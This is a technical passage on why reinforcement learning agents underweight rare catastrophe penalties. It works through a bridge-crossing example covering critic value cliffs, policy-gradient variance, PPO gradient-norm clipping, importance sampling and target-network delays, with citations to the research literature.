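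Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* that a critic's mean absolute error is a better guide than its mean squared error to how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. Squaring makes one error of 10,000 count as much as a hundred million errors of 1. In their experiments with linear models, cross-entropy losses could outperform the squared loss. These results do not establish whether such losses preserve the full size of a catastrophe penalty.

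*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) states most directly that larger reward scales produce larger errors and gradients in a squared-error critic, and that these can dominate a shared value function. The paper cites earlier work for this and did not set out to test it. In its experiments, agents learned from many variants of a reward at once, with the reward's components multiplied by factors between 0.25 and 4. The researchers saw no instability beyond that of the original algorithms, one of which used a plain squared-error critic without reward normalization. This is reassuring about moderate differences in scale, but a factor of 4 is far below 10,000, so the result doesn't settle the bridge example.

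### The value cliff

A large penalty also changes the shape of the function that the critic has to fit. Suppose the agent can choose where on the bridge deck to walk, and a fall is unavoidable beyond a certain line. The value is about 1 one centimetre inside the line, where the agent can still keep its balance, and about −10,000 one centimetre beyond it. The critic therefore has to fit a drop of about 10,000 over two centimetres.

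A network whose output can change by at most 1,000 per centimetre needs about 10 cm to move from one level to the other. If those 10 cm lie on the safe side, safe positions receive large negative values and the agent avoids them. The extra margin may be welcome, as it was in Hao's robot-arm experiment, but here its width depends on how the network happens to fit the values. If the 10 cm lie on the fatal side, the critic understates the penalty just beyond the line, where it matters most. If the critic values the first positions there at −400, and a gust pushes the agent into them once in 1,000 crossings, the effective penalty is 400 and the agent crosses.

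Smooth tasks don't have this problem. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) restates a theorem by Rachelson and Lagoudakis that if rewards and transitions change at a limited rate from one state to the next, so does the optimal value function. A sudden penalty violates the condition on rewards, or meets it only if the limit is enormous.

#### Slow fitting

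*CACTO-BIC* (2026), a paper on robot control, states that a critic makes larger errors near abrupt changes because its activation functions are continuous and cannot represent such changes accurately. However, a continuous function can be very steep if its weights are large enough. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that training time often limits the critic more than continuity does.

The test problem had a single state variable between 0 and 1, a reward equal to the state, and two actions with randomly drawn, kinked transition functions. The optimal value function was jagged, and a four-layer network trained by Q-learning for 400 passes through the data fitted it poorly. The same network did no better when trained directly on the true values, which rules out bootstrapping as the cause. Tripling the number of layers didn't help either. The original network fitted well after 2,000 passes.

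The explanation is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. In the linearized theory, the error in each component of the function shrinks as

$$|e_i(t)| = e^{-\alpha\lambda_i t}\,|e_i(0)|,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is small for rapidly varying components. A cliff needs many of those. The penalty enters through the starting error $e_i(0)$. Reducing an error of 10,000 to 0.5 takes about 14 times as many updates as reducing an error of 1 to 0.5 in the same component. Meanwhile, the leftover error can exceed the differences between ordinary actions.

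To fix this, Yang and colleagues first feed the input through learned sine functions. On the test problem, this gave a near-perfect fit after 400 passes and reduced the kernel between different states. But sine functions can cause errors at a safety boundary. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) compared two learned safety functions for a drone that had to avoid a gate. The one built on a sinusoidal network showed strong ripples and missed the true values near the gate. The two methods also trained the network differently, so the sine functions may not be the only cause.

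#### Cliffs without a penalty

Values can drop sharply even in a task with no explicit penalty. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, studied Cart-Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The reward was at most 1 per step and failure ended the episode, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ no value could exceed 100. They removed the commonly suspected causes of instability one at a time, first replacing bootstrapped targets with simulated returns and then replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics. On average, only 28% of training iterations produced a policy that reliably kept the pole up. In one run, the policy from iteration 18 balanced the pole from every starting state, but the policy from iteration 19 failed completely, even though it was trained on the true values of the iteration 18 policy.

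When the researchers plotted those values against the pole's angle, they found jumps between neighbouring angles that the network had averaged over. They then retrained the network on identical targets with 100 different random seeds. Performance varied widely, and validation error did not predict it.

Wissmann and colleagues conclude that fitting such a function is ill-posed. That may be too strong a conclusion from one benchmark and a network with 64 hidden units, especially since Yang and colleagues fixed a similar underfit by training longer. But Wissmann and colleagues reported that longer training made no significant difference, and their access to true values makes their diagnosis more convincing than most. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) points out that without true values, nobody can tell whether a learner failed because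 of the function's shape or because of ordinary approximation and optimization errors.

Rescaling all the rewards is a common suggestion. *One for All* (2026) recommends it after finding errors of around 10 on values of around 100 in a robot manipulation task with a discontinuous value function. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to handle, but the discontinuity stays just as large relative to the other values.

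A lower discount factor can smooth the sharp drop in value near a catastrophe. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) reports that a high $\gamma$ can create discontinuities that destabilize learning, and that 0.95 avoided them in its drone-racing and highway tasks. However, a lower $\gamma$ also makes distant penalties count for less. At 0.95, a penalty of 10,000 that lies 100 steps ahead is discounted to about 59.

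### Forgetting the catastrophe

Even a critic that has learned the low values near a catastrophe may lose them once the policy improves and catastrophes drop out of the replay buffer. In a network, updates for common states keep changing parameters that also determine the estimate for the dangerous state, and no new data pull that estimate back down. A table of values avoids this problem because each entry stays the same until the agent revisits that state.

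A buffer that never discards anything only slows the process, because the share of catastrophes in it still shrinks towards zero. Yang and colleagues cite a sufficient condition for convergence, due to Achiam, that illustrates the problem. For each state-action pair, the influence of all other pairs on it, weighted by how often each appears in the data, must not exceed a small fraction of the pair's influence on itself, weighted by its own frequency. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that fraction is 1/199. The condition fails for a dangerous pair that the agent has almost stopped visiting, unless the other pairs have almost no influence on it.

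*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* demonstrates the effect with a toy task called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, starting each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. Each action moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward at every step equals the position, so it is greatest high on the right of the hill. The player falls to its death if it goes beyond either end.

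The solution is to go left above a threshold and right below it. A DQN with one hidden layer of 128 units quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, and it kept dying periodically. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the reward, which rises all the way to the edge. When the training data no longer includes falls, the critic extends the upward trend past the edge. In Cart-Pole, where the agent earned 1 for every step until the pole fell or the cart left the screen, the same kind of DQN settled into a constant rate of catastrophes. Sampling catastrophic states more often during training did not improve results in these tasks, but adding a separately trained danger model did.

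These experiments did not vary $M$, so they do not show whether a larger penalty would have helped. In both tasks, as the paper describes them, the plain DQN lost only its future rewards in a catastrophe. The Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues is better evidence on this point, because its agents kept relearning a penalty that was already large enough.

A simple calculation shows why raising $M$ helps so little. Suppose that, once the agent stops crossing the bridge, updates for other states erode the effective penalty by 1% every 1,000 updates. The agent crosses again when the effective penalty falls below 499:

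| Catastrophe penalty $M$ | Updates until the agent crosses again |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | about 300,000 |
| 100,000 | about 530,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 760,000 |

The erosion rate is invented, but for any constant rate the delay grows only with the logarithm of $M$. A penalty 100 times as large delays the next collapse about two and a half times as long, and that collapse then produces an error 100 times as large.

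## Return variance and policy-gradient noise

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, does not use a critic. It weights each action by the return that followed it, so no network has to fit the drop in value at a catastrophe. But it still averages over returns, and a rare, huge penalty makes that average very noisy.

### The variance of a rare penalty

A crossing returns 1 with probability $1-p$ and $-M$ with probability $p$. The two outcomes lie $M+1$ apart, so the variance of the return is

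$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = (M+1)^2\,p(1-p) \approx M^2 p(1-p).$$

In the bridge example, the variance is about 99,920, which gives a standard deviation of 316 around a mean of −9. The standard error of an average over $n$ crossings is $316/\sqrt{n}$. After 1,000 crossings it is 10, which is larger than the magnitude of the mean being estimated. Reducing it to 1 takes about 100,000 crossings, during which the bridge collapses about 100 times.

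In a run of 1,000 crossings, the average depends almost entirely on the number of collapses:

| Collapses in 1,000 crossings | Probability | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 37% | −9.0 |
| 2 | 18% | −19.0 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −29.0 or lower |

Crossing looks better than the detour only in the first row. A single collapse is enough to rank the two actions correctly, so ranking them takes much less data than measuring the value of crossing. An agent still needs about 4,600 crossings for a 99% chance of seeing a collapse.

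The size of the penalty, $M$, does not affect the relative precision of the agent's estimate of the catastrophe's contribution $pM$, because the standard error divided by $pM$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives an example from vehicle testing in which estimating a failure probability of one in a million to within 1% takes $10^{10}$ simulations.

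The effect of a rarer disaster takes more samples to estimate to a given absolute error, even if the expected penalty stays the same. Suppose the bridge collapses once in 100,000 crossings and the designer raises $M$ to 1,000,000 to compensate. The catastrophe still contributes −10 to the value of crossing, but estimating that contribution with a standard error of 1 now takes about 10 million crossings.

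### The REINFORCE gradient at the bridge

REINFORCE estimates the direction in which the policy's parameters $\theta$ should move by averaging this quantity over episodes:

$$\hat g = R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Let the policy have a single parameter, a logit $\theta$ that gives a crossing probability of $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The derivative of the log-probability is then $1-q$ for crossing and $-q$ for the detour. At $\theta = 0$ the agent crosses half the time, and there are three kinds of episode:

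| Episode | Probability | Return | Contribution to the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful crossing | 0.4995 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Collapse | 0.0005 | −10,000 | −5,000 |

Weighting the contributions by their probabilities gives −2.375, which matches the exact gradient:

$$q(1-q)\,[Q(\text{cross}) - Q(\text{detour})] = 0.25 \times (-9.501) = -2.375$$

The negative sign means that the policy should cross less often, so REINFORCE is right on average.

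Few individual updates resemble that average. In a batch of 100 episodes with 50 crossings and no collapse, the gradient is $(50 \times 0.5 - 50 \times 0.25)/100 = +0.125$, which makes crossing more likely. About 95% of batches contain no collapse ($0.9995^{100} \approx 0.951$). A batch with one collapse has a gradient of about −50. The agent has about an even chance of going 14 batches in a row without a collapse, becoming more likely to cross as it does. A batch needs about 2,200 episodes for the standard error of its gradient to fall to the size of the average gradient.

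Changing which actions the agent samples helps only a little. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) chooses a data-collection policy to minimize gradient variance, then corrects for the difference between that policy and the one it is training. Such a method could make the agent cross the bridge in every training episode, which would double the frequency of collapses from one in 2,000 episodes to one in 1,000, but it can't make each crossing more likely to end in collapse.

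Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used policy gradient method that limits how much one round of updates can change action probabilities. In an illustrative experiment, *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found that this limit prevented severe instability but barely reduced the variance. Gradients taken through a learned value function were much steadier. When a catastrophe is rare, however, that value function has to learn from the same few collapses.

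### What a baseline removes

The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the return. The advantage uses $V_\pi(s)$ as its baseline. Any $b$ that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the derivative of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's actions.

With a baseline of $b = 0.75$, the average return when nothing goes wrong, a successful crossing contributes $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ to the gradient, and a detour contributes $-0.25 \times (-0.5) = 0.125$. The baseline therefore removes all noise from batches without a collapse, which have a gradient of exactly +0.125 however many episodes were crossings, but a collapse still contributes −5,000.

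The baseline that minimizes the total variance here is the true mean return, −4.25. It reduces the gradient variance by less than 0.04% and makes batches without a collapse noisier than $b = 0.75$ does, since a successful crossing now contributes +2.6 and a detour −2.4.

A baseline that depends only on the state can't remove most of the noise, which comes mainly from whether the bridge collapses. The agent finds that out only after choosing to cross, so the baseline is the same for the crossing that fails and the 999 that succeed. An exact action-value critic would reduce the variance to zero. If the algorithm replaced sampled returns with the true advantages of −4.75 and +4.75, every episode would contribute −2.375 to the gradient estimate. But the critic needs about 100,000 crossings to learn the value of crossing to within 1, unless it starts with other knowledge. Bootstrapping from later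 estimates doesn't add information about collapses the agent hasn't experienced.

### Clipping the gradient norm

An update of −50 among updates of +0.125 looks like a numerical fault, and most PPO code contains a safeguard against such updates. It computes the length of the gradient vector and, if this exceeds a limit $c$, shrinks the whole vector to that length:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

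A common limit is 0.5. At the bridge, the ordinary gradient of +0.125 is below the limit and passes unchanged, while the collapse gradient of −50 becomes −0.5. The average update is now

$$0.951 \times 0.125 - 0.049 \times 0.5 \approx +0.094.$$

The sign has reversed, so the average update makes crossing more likely. The effective penalty at this point is about 120, well below the threshold of 499, because a penalty of that size would produce the same average update under exact learning. Raising $M$, even to a million, would not help, because with one collapse in the batch every penalty above about 125 reaches the limit and produces the same −0.5. For this batch size, only a limit above about 2.4 restores the correct sign.

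Clipping doesn't quite lead to an agent that always crosses. As the crossing probability approaches 1, ordinary gradients shrink towards zero, while a batch with a collapse still produces an update of −0.5 until the policy is nearly certain to cross. The average update becomes zero at a crossing rate of about 90%, so the policy drifts towards that rate. The outcome depends on the batch size:

| Episodes per batch | Batches with a collapse, at 50% crossing | Average clipped update, at 50% crossing | Crossing rate the policy drifts towards |
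| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 3% | +0.105 | 93% |
| 100 | 5% | +0.094 | 90% |
| 500 | 22% | −0.013 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 39% | −0.121 | 0% |

Larger batches help because they average the collapse with ordinary episodes before clipping. An engineer might choose the batch size for speed or memory without realizing that it also affects how much the catastrophe counts in training.

With a baseline of $b = -4.25$, clipping also shortens some of the noisier ordinary gradients, but the average update for a batch of 100 still has the wrong sign, at about +0.09.

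#### Defaults in PPO code

PPO implementations commonly clip the global gradient norm by default. CleanRL, a collection of reference implementations, lists this clipping among the details it takes from OpenAI's PPO code. The limit is 0.5 by default in Stable-Baselines3 1.0 and PARL, and also 0.5 in the example configuration in skrl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*. Stable-Baselines3's current code, *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, still has the limit as a parameter. RLlib, Ray's reinforcement learning library, clips the global norm only if the user sets a limit.

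Version 1.0 of Stable-Baselines3 also divides its data into batches of 64 steps by default. Each episode in the bridge example is one step, so this corresponds to the first row of the table. The table matches real PPO only partly, because these libraries also use Adam and often divide the advantages by their standard deviation, which shrinks the collapse's advantage before clipping.

Norm clipping usually uses the length of the whole gradient. OpenDILab's *PyTorch implementation of grad_clip_norm* computes it over all parameters together, as if they formed a single vector. When the actor and critic share an optimizer, a large critic gradient therefore also shrinks the actor's update, according to the documentation of rl4burn, a small library.

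The critic's gradient is large when a batch contains a collapse. Suppose the critic is a single value estimate of 0.75, and its squared error has a weight of 0.5 in the loss. One collapse in a batch of 100 then produces a gradient of about 100 for the critic and about −50 for the actor. The combined gradient has a length of about 112, so clipping it to 0.5 shrinks the actor's part to −0.22. The average update towards crossing rises from +0.094 to about +0.108.

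### Update size near a reward threshold

Removing the limit can cause a different failure, in which a single collapse almost stops the agent from crossing. With a learning rate of 0.1, an unclipped collapse gradient of −50 changes the logit by −5 and cuts the crossing probability from 50% to 0.7% in one update. Returning to 50% would then take about 3,200 batches without a collapse. The update is in the right direction for the original bridge but the wrong direction for the sturdier one, which collapses once in 100,000 crossings.

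*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studied how one update can push a policy into a region from which it learns little. The agent took part in five auctions per episode against an opponent that always bid 5. It paid whenever it won and received the value of the items at the end, for a total of at most 25. Bids just above 5 were the most profitable. An agent that always bid below 5 won nothing and earned exactly zero. The setting has no catastrophe penalty, so the experiment concerns the effect of update size near a sharp threshold, not of a large $M$.

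Without a baseline, an episode with zero return contributes nothing to the REINFORCE gradient. If an update moves most bids below 5, the agent rarely samples the outcomes that could move them back up. Kumar and colleagues started the policy with bids around 10, well inside the profitable region, and ran three random seeds per setting. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, all three REINFORCE runs improved briefly and then fell to nearly zero reward, with or without a baseline.

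To control the update size, they made the learning rate depend on the gradient:

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + 10^{-12}}}$$

This rule keeps every step no longer than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With it, REINFORCE maintained high reward for 1,000 rounds of training in all three runs at every $\epsilon$ tested. A smoother output function for the policy also helped.

Actor-critic agents remained less reliable. With both the bounded step and the smoother output, all three runs at the largest $\epsilon$ earned substantial reward and then dropped to nearly zero. Kumar and colleagues examined the critic shortly before a similar failure in a run with a fixed learning rate. The true value was about 10 for bids just below the threshold and about 15 just above it, but the critic's estimates implied about 0 and −5. Because the critic valued the lower bids more highly, even small updates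 would have moved the policy towards losing bids.

Their remedy for REINFORCE would do harm at the bridge because it gives nearly every update the same length, stretching the ordinary +0.125 and shrinking the −50 until they count equally. With batches of 100, about 95% of the steps would then point towards crossing and 5% away from it. An overlarge step in the auction is usually an accident of sampling, but at the bridge the penalty enters the average through the size of the rare step, so shortening only that step also reduces the effective penalty.

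### Sampling the catastrophe more often

Increasing the number of collapses in the data reduces the noise without weakening the penalty, provided the algorithm corrects for the difference. This is importance sampling. A simulator makes the bridge collapse with probability $\hat p$ instead of $p$, and the algorithm multiplies each return by the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one:

$$w_{\text{collapse}} = \frac{p}{\hat p}, \qquad w_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}$$

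With $\hat p = 0.5$, a collapse counts as $-10{,}000 \times 0.002 = -20$ and a success as $1 \times 1.998 \approx 2$. Their average is still −9.001, but estimating it with a standard error of 1 takes about 120 crossings instead of 100,000.

| Collapse probability in the simulator | Standard deviation of a weighted return | Crossings for a standard error of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 (true value) | 316 | 100,000 |
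| 0.01 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 920 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 120 |
| 0.91 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 120 |

The best setting is 0.91 because, in absolute terms, the collapse contributes 10 to the value and success contributes 0.999, so the collapse accounts for about 91% of the total. At higher settings, successes become the rare event.

Importance sampling also removes the conflict with gradient clipping. At $\hat p = 0.5$, the gradient from a batch of 100 episodes averages −2.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so virtually every batch points away from the bridge. Clipping to 0.5 then shortens the updates without changing their average direction.

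#### Evaluating a fixed policy

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, developed this idea for estimating the value of a fixed policy. As it learns, their algorithm sets the simulated event probability in proportion to the event's estimated contribution to the value. They assume that the events occur independently of the agent's actions, as a gust of wind or an equipment failure might. Their method needs a list of the rare states, the true event probability, and a simulator in which the simulated probability can be adjusted.

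In one test, a state had a 0.001 probability of leading to an event with an average reward of about 10,000. The reward was positive because another algorithm in the comparison required it. Ordinary temporal-difference learning updates a value estimate after every transition. The new method was more accurate even though Frank and colleagues allowed temporal-difference learning 2,300 steps for each step of the new method.

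They also evaluated a plan for a telecommunications network connecting ten cities. A link failed about once every four years, and the resulting penalties far exceeded ordinary revenue. The algorithm settled on simulating one failure per link about every 54 days. Its estimate converged quickly, while the ordinary method's estimate fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

The correction depends on knowing $p$. If a designer believes that the bridge collapses once in 10,000 crossings when the true rate is once in 1,000, the weights make each collapse count a tenth as much as it should. The effective penalty then falls from 10,000 to about 1,000, which still passes the test at the bridge. Underestimating the rate by a factor of 25 would reduce the penalty to about 400, which fails the test.

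Longer tasks add another difficulty because the weights of successive steps multiply. If an episode has 100 crossings and the simulator uses $\hat p = 0.5$, an episode without a collapse has a weight of $1.998^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, and almost never occurs. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* uses a smoothing parameter to reduce the gap between the largest and smallest weights while learning where to sample. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) instead learns modified transition probabilities that lead to the rare event efficiently.

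#### Learning a policy

The same idea can help an agent choose its actions. *FIRE* (2022) applies it to Q-learning for deciding where to run online services and whether to keep backups. According to the paper, an agent trained at natural failure rates may learn to skip backups to save on storage costs. The algorithm therefore raises the failure rate in a simulator, corrects for the increase, and then uses the learned policy at natural rates.

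In *OFFER*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) applied importance sampling to policy gradients. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the simulator's conditions to minimize the variance of the gradient. They tested it on mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times as large.

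An ordinary policy gradient made almost no progress on the overall score because it learned only how to drive in the normal episodes, which made up nearly all its data but contributed almost nothing to the expected return. OFFER eventually sampled the rare landscape about 80% of the time and did much better overall, although it learned more slowly on the normal landscape. It can be used without knowing in advance which events matter, but it needs a model of the transition probabilities to compute its weights.

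Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, did without that model. Before each policy update, their method predicts which simulator conditions will lead to the best next policy, using a statistical model of earlier updates and a compact summary of the current policy. The updates carry no importance weights and can be biased. To limit the bias, the method evaluates each new policy by its expected return under the true distribution of conditions. It therefore needs that distribution and a simulator in which it can set the conditions, preferably only a few.

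In one task, an agent earned more the closer it walked to a cliff whose position varied, and a fall cost 5,000. In another, a simulated four-legged robot had a 5% chance of suffering damage, with a large penalty, when it moved faster than a set speed. These are the median expected returns over ten runs:

| Training conditions | Cliff | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True distribution | −135.5 | −1,669.4 |
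| Random choice of distribution | 358.9 | 575.6 |
| Fingerprint Policy Optimisation | 441.5 | 674.2 |

Much of the gain on the robot task came from seeing the damage more often. Even training with a fixed damage probability between 0.3 and 0.7 eventually produced equally good policies, although learning was slower at first. The robot should slow down whether the risk is 5% or 50%. When the right response depends on the probability, raising it without a correction changes the problem. For example, an agent trained on the sturdier bridge with a 50% collapse rate would wrongly learn to avoid it.

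All these methods rely on control over the simulator. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021) studied a task in which the learner cannot control how often important events occur. An agent had to find a good partner among many that would never cooperate. PPO did much worse as willing partners became rarer, whereas an evolution strategy, which compares the total scores of whole policies, was unaffected. However, the rare events were opportunities for reward rather than catastrophes, and the researchers lengthened the episodes so that each contained about 100 of these events on average. If an evolution strategy scored a policy on 100 bridge crossings, there would be no collapse in the sample 90% of the time.

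### Extrapolating from smaller losses

A designer without an adjustable simulator can sometimes estimate rare losses from more common ones. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) did this in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, where they minimized conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of cases, rather than maximizing expected return. With $\alpha = 0.998$ and 2,000 simulated episodes, a direct average would use only four observations.

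Their method uses all the losses above a lower threshold $u$, perhaps the worst 10%, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. Extreme value theory shows that this distribution approximates the tail of many common distributions. It has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, with larger $\xi$ meaning a heavier tail. For $0 < \xi < 1$, the estimated average of the worst cases is

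$$u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right), \qquad s = \frac{P(\text{loss} > u)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The algorithm changes each policy parameter slightly, recomputes this estimate and moves in the direction that reduces it.

Davar and colleagues tested the method on a financial hedging problem in which the policy was a single number, the share of one type of risk to offset. They used $\alpha = 0.999$ and found the best share, about 0.60, by brute force with a million simulations for each candidate value. Their method came closer to this share than direct averaging did, especially with only 1,000 simulated paths per estimate, but neither converged to it exactly. Because the algorithm needs a separate batch of simulations for each parameter, it suits policies with few parameters rather than large neural networks.

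Extrapolation also requires losses of intermediate size that belong to the same tail as the catastrophe. A hedging portfolio has them, since moderate shortfalls are common and severe ones are rare. The bridge has no returns between 1 and −10,000. After 1,000 successful crossings, all the returns are identical, and no curve fitted to them can be used to predict that the next crossing might have a return of −10,000.

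## Bootstrapping and target networks

So far the agent has chosen and crossed in a single step, so the critic has not needed to bootstrap. In most tasks the decisive choice comes well before the catastrophe, and the critic has to propagate the penalty back to that choice.

Suppose the agent decides at a fork, $s_0$, ten steps before the bridge. One road leads through $s_1$ to $s_9$ and reaches the bridge at $s_{10}$, where the agent must cross. The other leads to the detour, which pays its 0.5 after the same number of steps. Neither road has a way back or any reward along it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two choices are worth

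$$Q(s_0, \text{bridge road}) = 0.99^{10} \times (-9.001) = -8.14, \qquad Q(s_0, \text{detour road}) = 0.99^{10} \times 0.5 = 0.45.$$

Discounting shrinks both values by the same factor, so the threshold for $M$ is still 499.

### How the penalty reaches the fork

When the bridge collapses, the episode ends and the target for crossing is −10,000, with nothing added from a next state. In a table of values, this update changes only the entry for $s_{10}$. The target for $s_9$ is $0 + 0.99\,Q(s_{10})$, so the entry for $s_9$ falls only after the entry for $s_{10}$ has fallen. Each earlier state's entry likewise falls only after the next state's entry has fallen.

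With a target network, each of these steps can happen only after the critic is copied to the target network again. Suppose the algorithm makes a copy every 10,000 updates. In the first period the critic learns that crossing is worth about −9, but the target network still holds the old estimate, so the targets for $s_9$ don't change. After the first copy the critic learns −8.91 for $s_9$, and after the second it learns −8.82 for $s_8$. The fork's estimate changes only after the tenth copy, about 100,000 updates after the critic learned the value of crossing the bridge.

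If the critic previously valued crossing at 1, the bridge road looks worth 0.90 at the fork throughout, and the agent keeps taking it. The agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) made one update every four steps. At that rate, 100,000 updates take about 36,000 trips over the bridge, with about 36 more collapses. Those agents copied the critic much more often, every 2,500 steps. At that interval, ten copies take about 2,300 trips, with two or three collapses, if each interval is long enough for the critic to fit its targets.

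Slow averaging, also called Polyak averaging, replaces the periodic copy. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) lists both as established designs, with copying in deep Q-learning and averaging in deep deterministic policy gradient, a method for continuous actions. After every update, the target network's parameters $\bar\theta$ move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the critic's parameters $\theta$:

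$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\theta + \tau\,\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.005$, the target network closes half of any gap to the critic in about 139 updates. Even with ten such delays in a row, half of a change at the bridge reaches the fork after about 1,900 updates, if the critic matches its targets immediately.

Multi-step targets shorten the chain instead. They add up $n$ observed rewards before bootstrapping:

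$$y = \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n}, a') + \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \gamma^j\, r_{t+j}$$

| Steps $n$ before bootstrapping | Copies before the fork's estimate changes | Updates | Targets at the fork within one period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 100,000 | one constant value |
| 3 | 3 | 30,000 | one constant value |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000 | one constant value |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | +0.90 or −9,044 |

At $n = 11$ the target includes the outcome of the crossing, so there is no delay, but the targets have a standard deviation of 286, the same sampling noise that affects REINFORCE. Smaller values of $n$ confine that noise to targets near the end of the road. In a task with random events along the way, each extra step adds more noise, and the observed rewards may come from actions that the agent would no longer choose.

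*Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several 20-step methods at copying periods of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The period mattered more for methods that rely heavily on bootstrapping than for 20-step Q-learning and the related method Sarsa.

### Stale targets

A copy also preserves the critic's error at the time of copying. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate for crossing falls far below zero after each collapse and then recovers, so at a random moment it has about a 58% chance of being above 0.5. The target network holds the copied estimate for 10,000 updates, and the critic fits $s_9$ to it almost exactly.

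The value estimate at the fork reflects the same snapshot ten target-network copies later. The estimates average to the correct value over time, but in about 58% of the periods between copies, the agent prefers the bridge road for the whole period. Lowering the learning rate makes the snapshots more accurate but requires longer periods, because the critic takes longer to fit each set of targets.

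Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, analyse this trade-off for tables of values. They treat each copying period as one approximate step of value iteration, the textbook procedure that recomputes every value from its successors. If $E_n$ is the largest error in the table before period $n$, and $\eta_n$ is the expected error from fitting that period's targets imperfectly, the expected error afterwards satisfies

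$$\mathbb{E}[E_{n+1}] \le \gamma E_n + \eta_n.$$

If the fitting error stays at $\eta$, this bound levels off at $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\eta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The bridge road is too short for errors to accumulate that much, but they can when an agent keeps returning to the same states.

On a gridworld and a lunar-landing task, Weissmann and colleagues found that training with short periods between target-network copies sometimes failed completely. With medium periods, the agent learned quickly but stopped improving, and with long ones it learned slowly but succeeded. Their theory supports lengthening the period by a factor of $\gamma^{-2/3}$ with each copy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the period doubles about every 103 copies.

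The analysis assumes bounded rewards, which allows for a penalty of 10,000, but the amount of data needed grows with the bound. The number of samples needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so multiplying all rewards by 100 while keeping the same absolute accuracy requires 10,000 times as many samples.

### Maximizing over noisy estimates

Q-learning bootstraps from the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest estimate tends to be one with a positive error. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove a lower bound on this bias. Suppose a state has $m$ equally good actions with true value $V$, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of $C$. Then

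$$\max_a Q(s,a) \ge V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

If the agent can choose among five planks when it crosses the bridge, and each collapses once in 1,000 crossings, then each plank is worth −9.001. After 250 crossings of each plank, the standard error of an estimate is about $316/\sqrt{250} = 20$. With errors this large, the bound puts the highest estimate at about $-9 + 20/\sqrt{4} = 1$, the value of a bridge that never collapses. The effective penalty passed back to earlier states on the road is then about zero.

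The sampling probabilities lead to the same result. Each plank has a 78% chance of surviving 250 crossings, so at least one of the five almost certainly has a clean record, and the maximum is that plank's estimate. A larger penalty doesn't help. At $M = 100{,}000$ the true value falls to about −99, but the standard error rises to 200 and the bias to 100, so the highest estimate is still about 1.

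Double Q-learning uses one critic to choose the action and another to value it. If the two critics learn from separate data, an action with no recorded catastrophes in one critic's data gets an unbiased estimate from the other. Double DQN, the version for neural networks, avoids training a second critic by using the target network to value the action. But the target network is an older copy of the same critic and has learned from much of the same data, so *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

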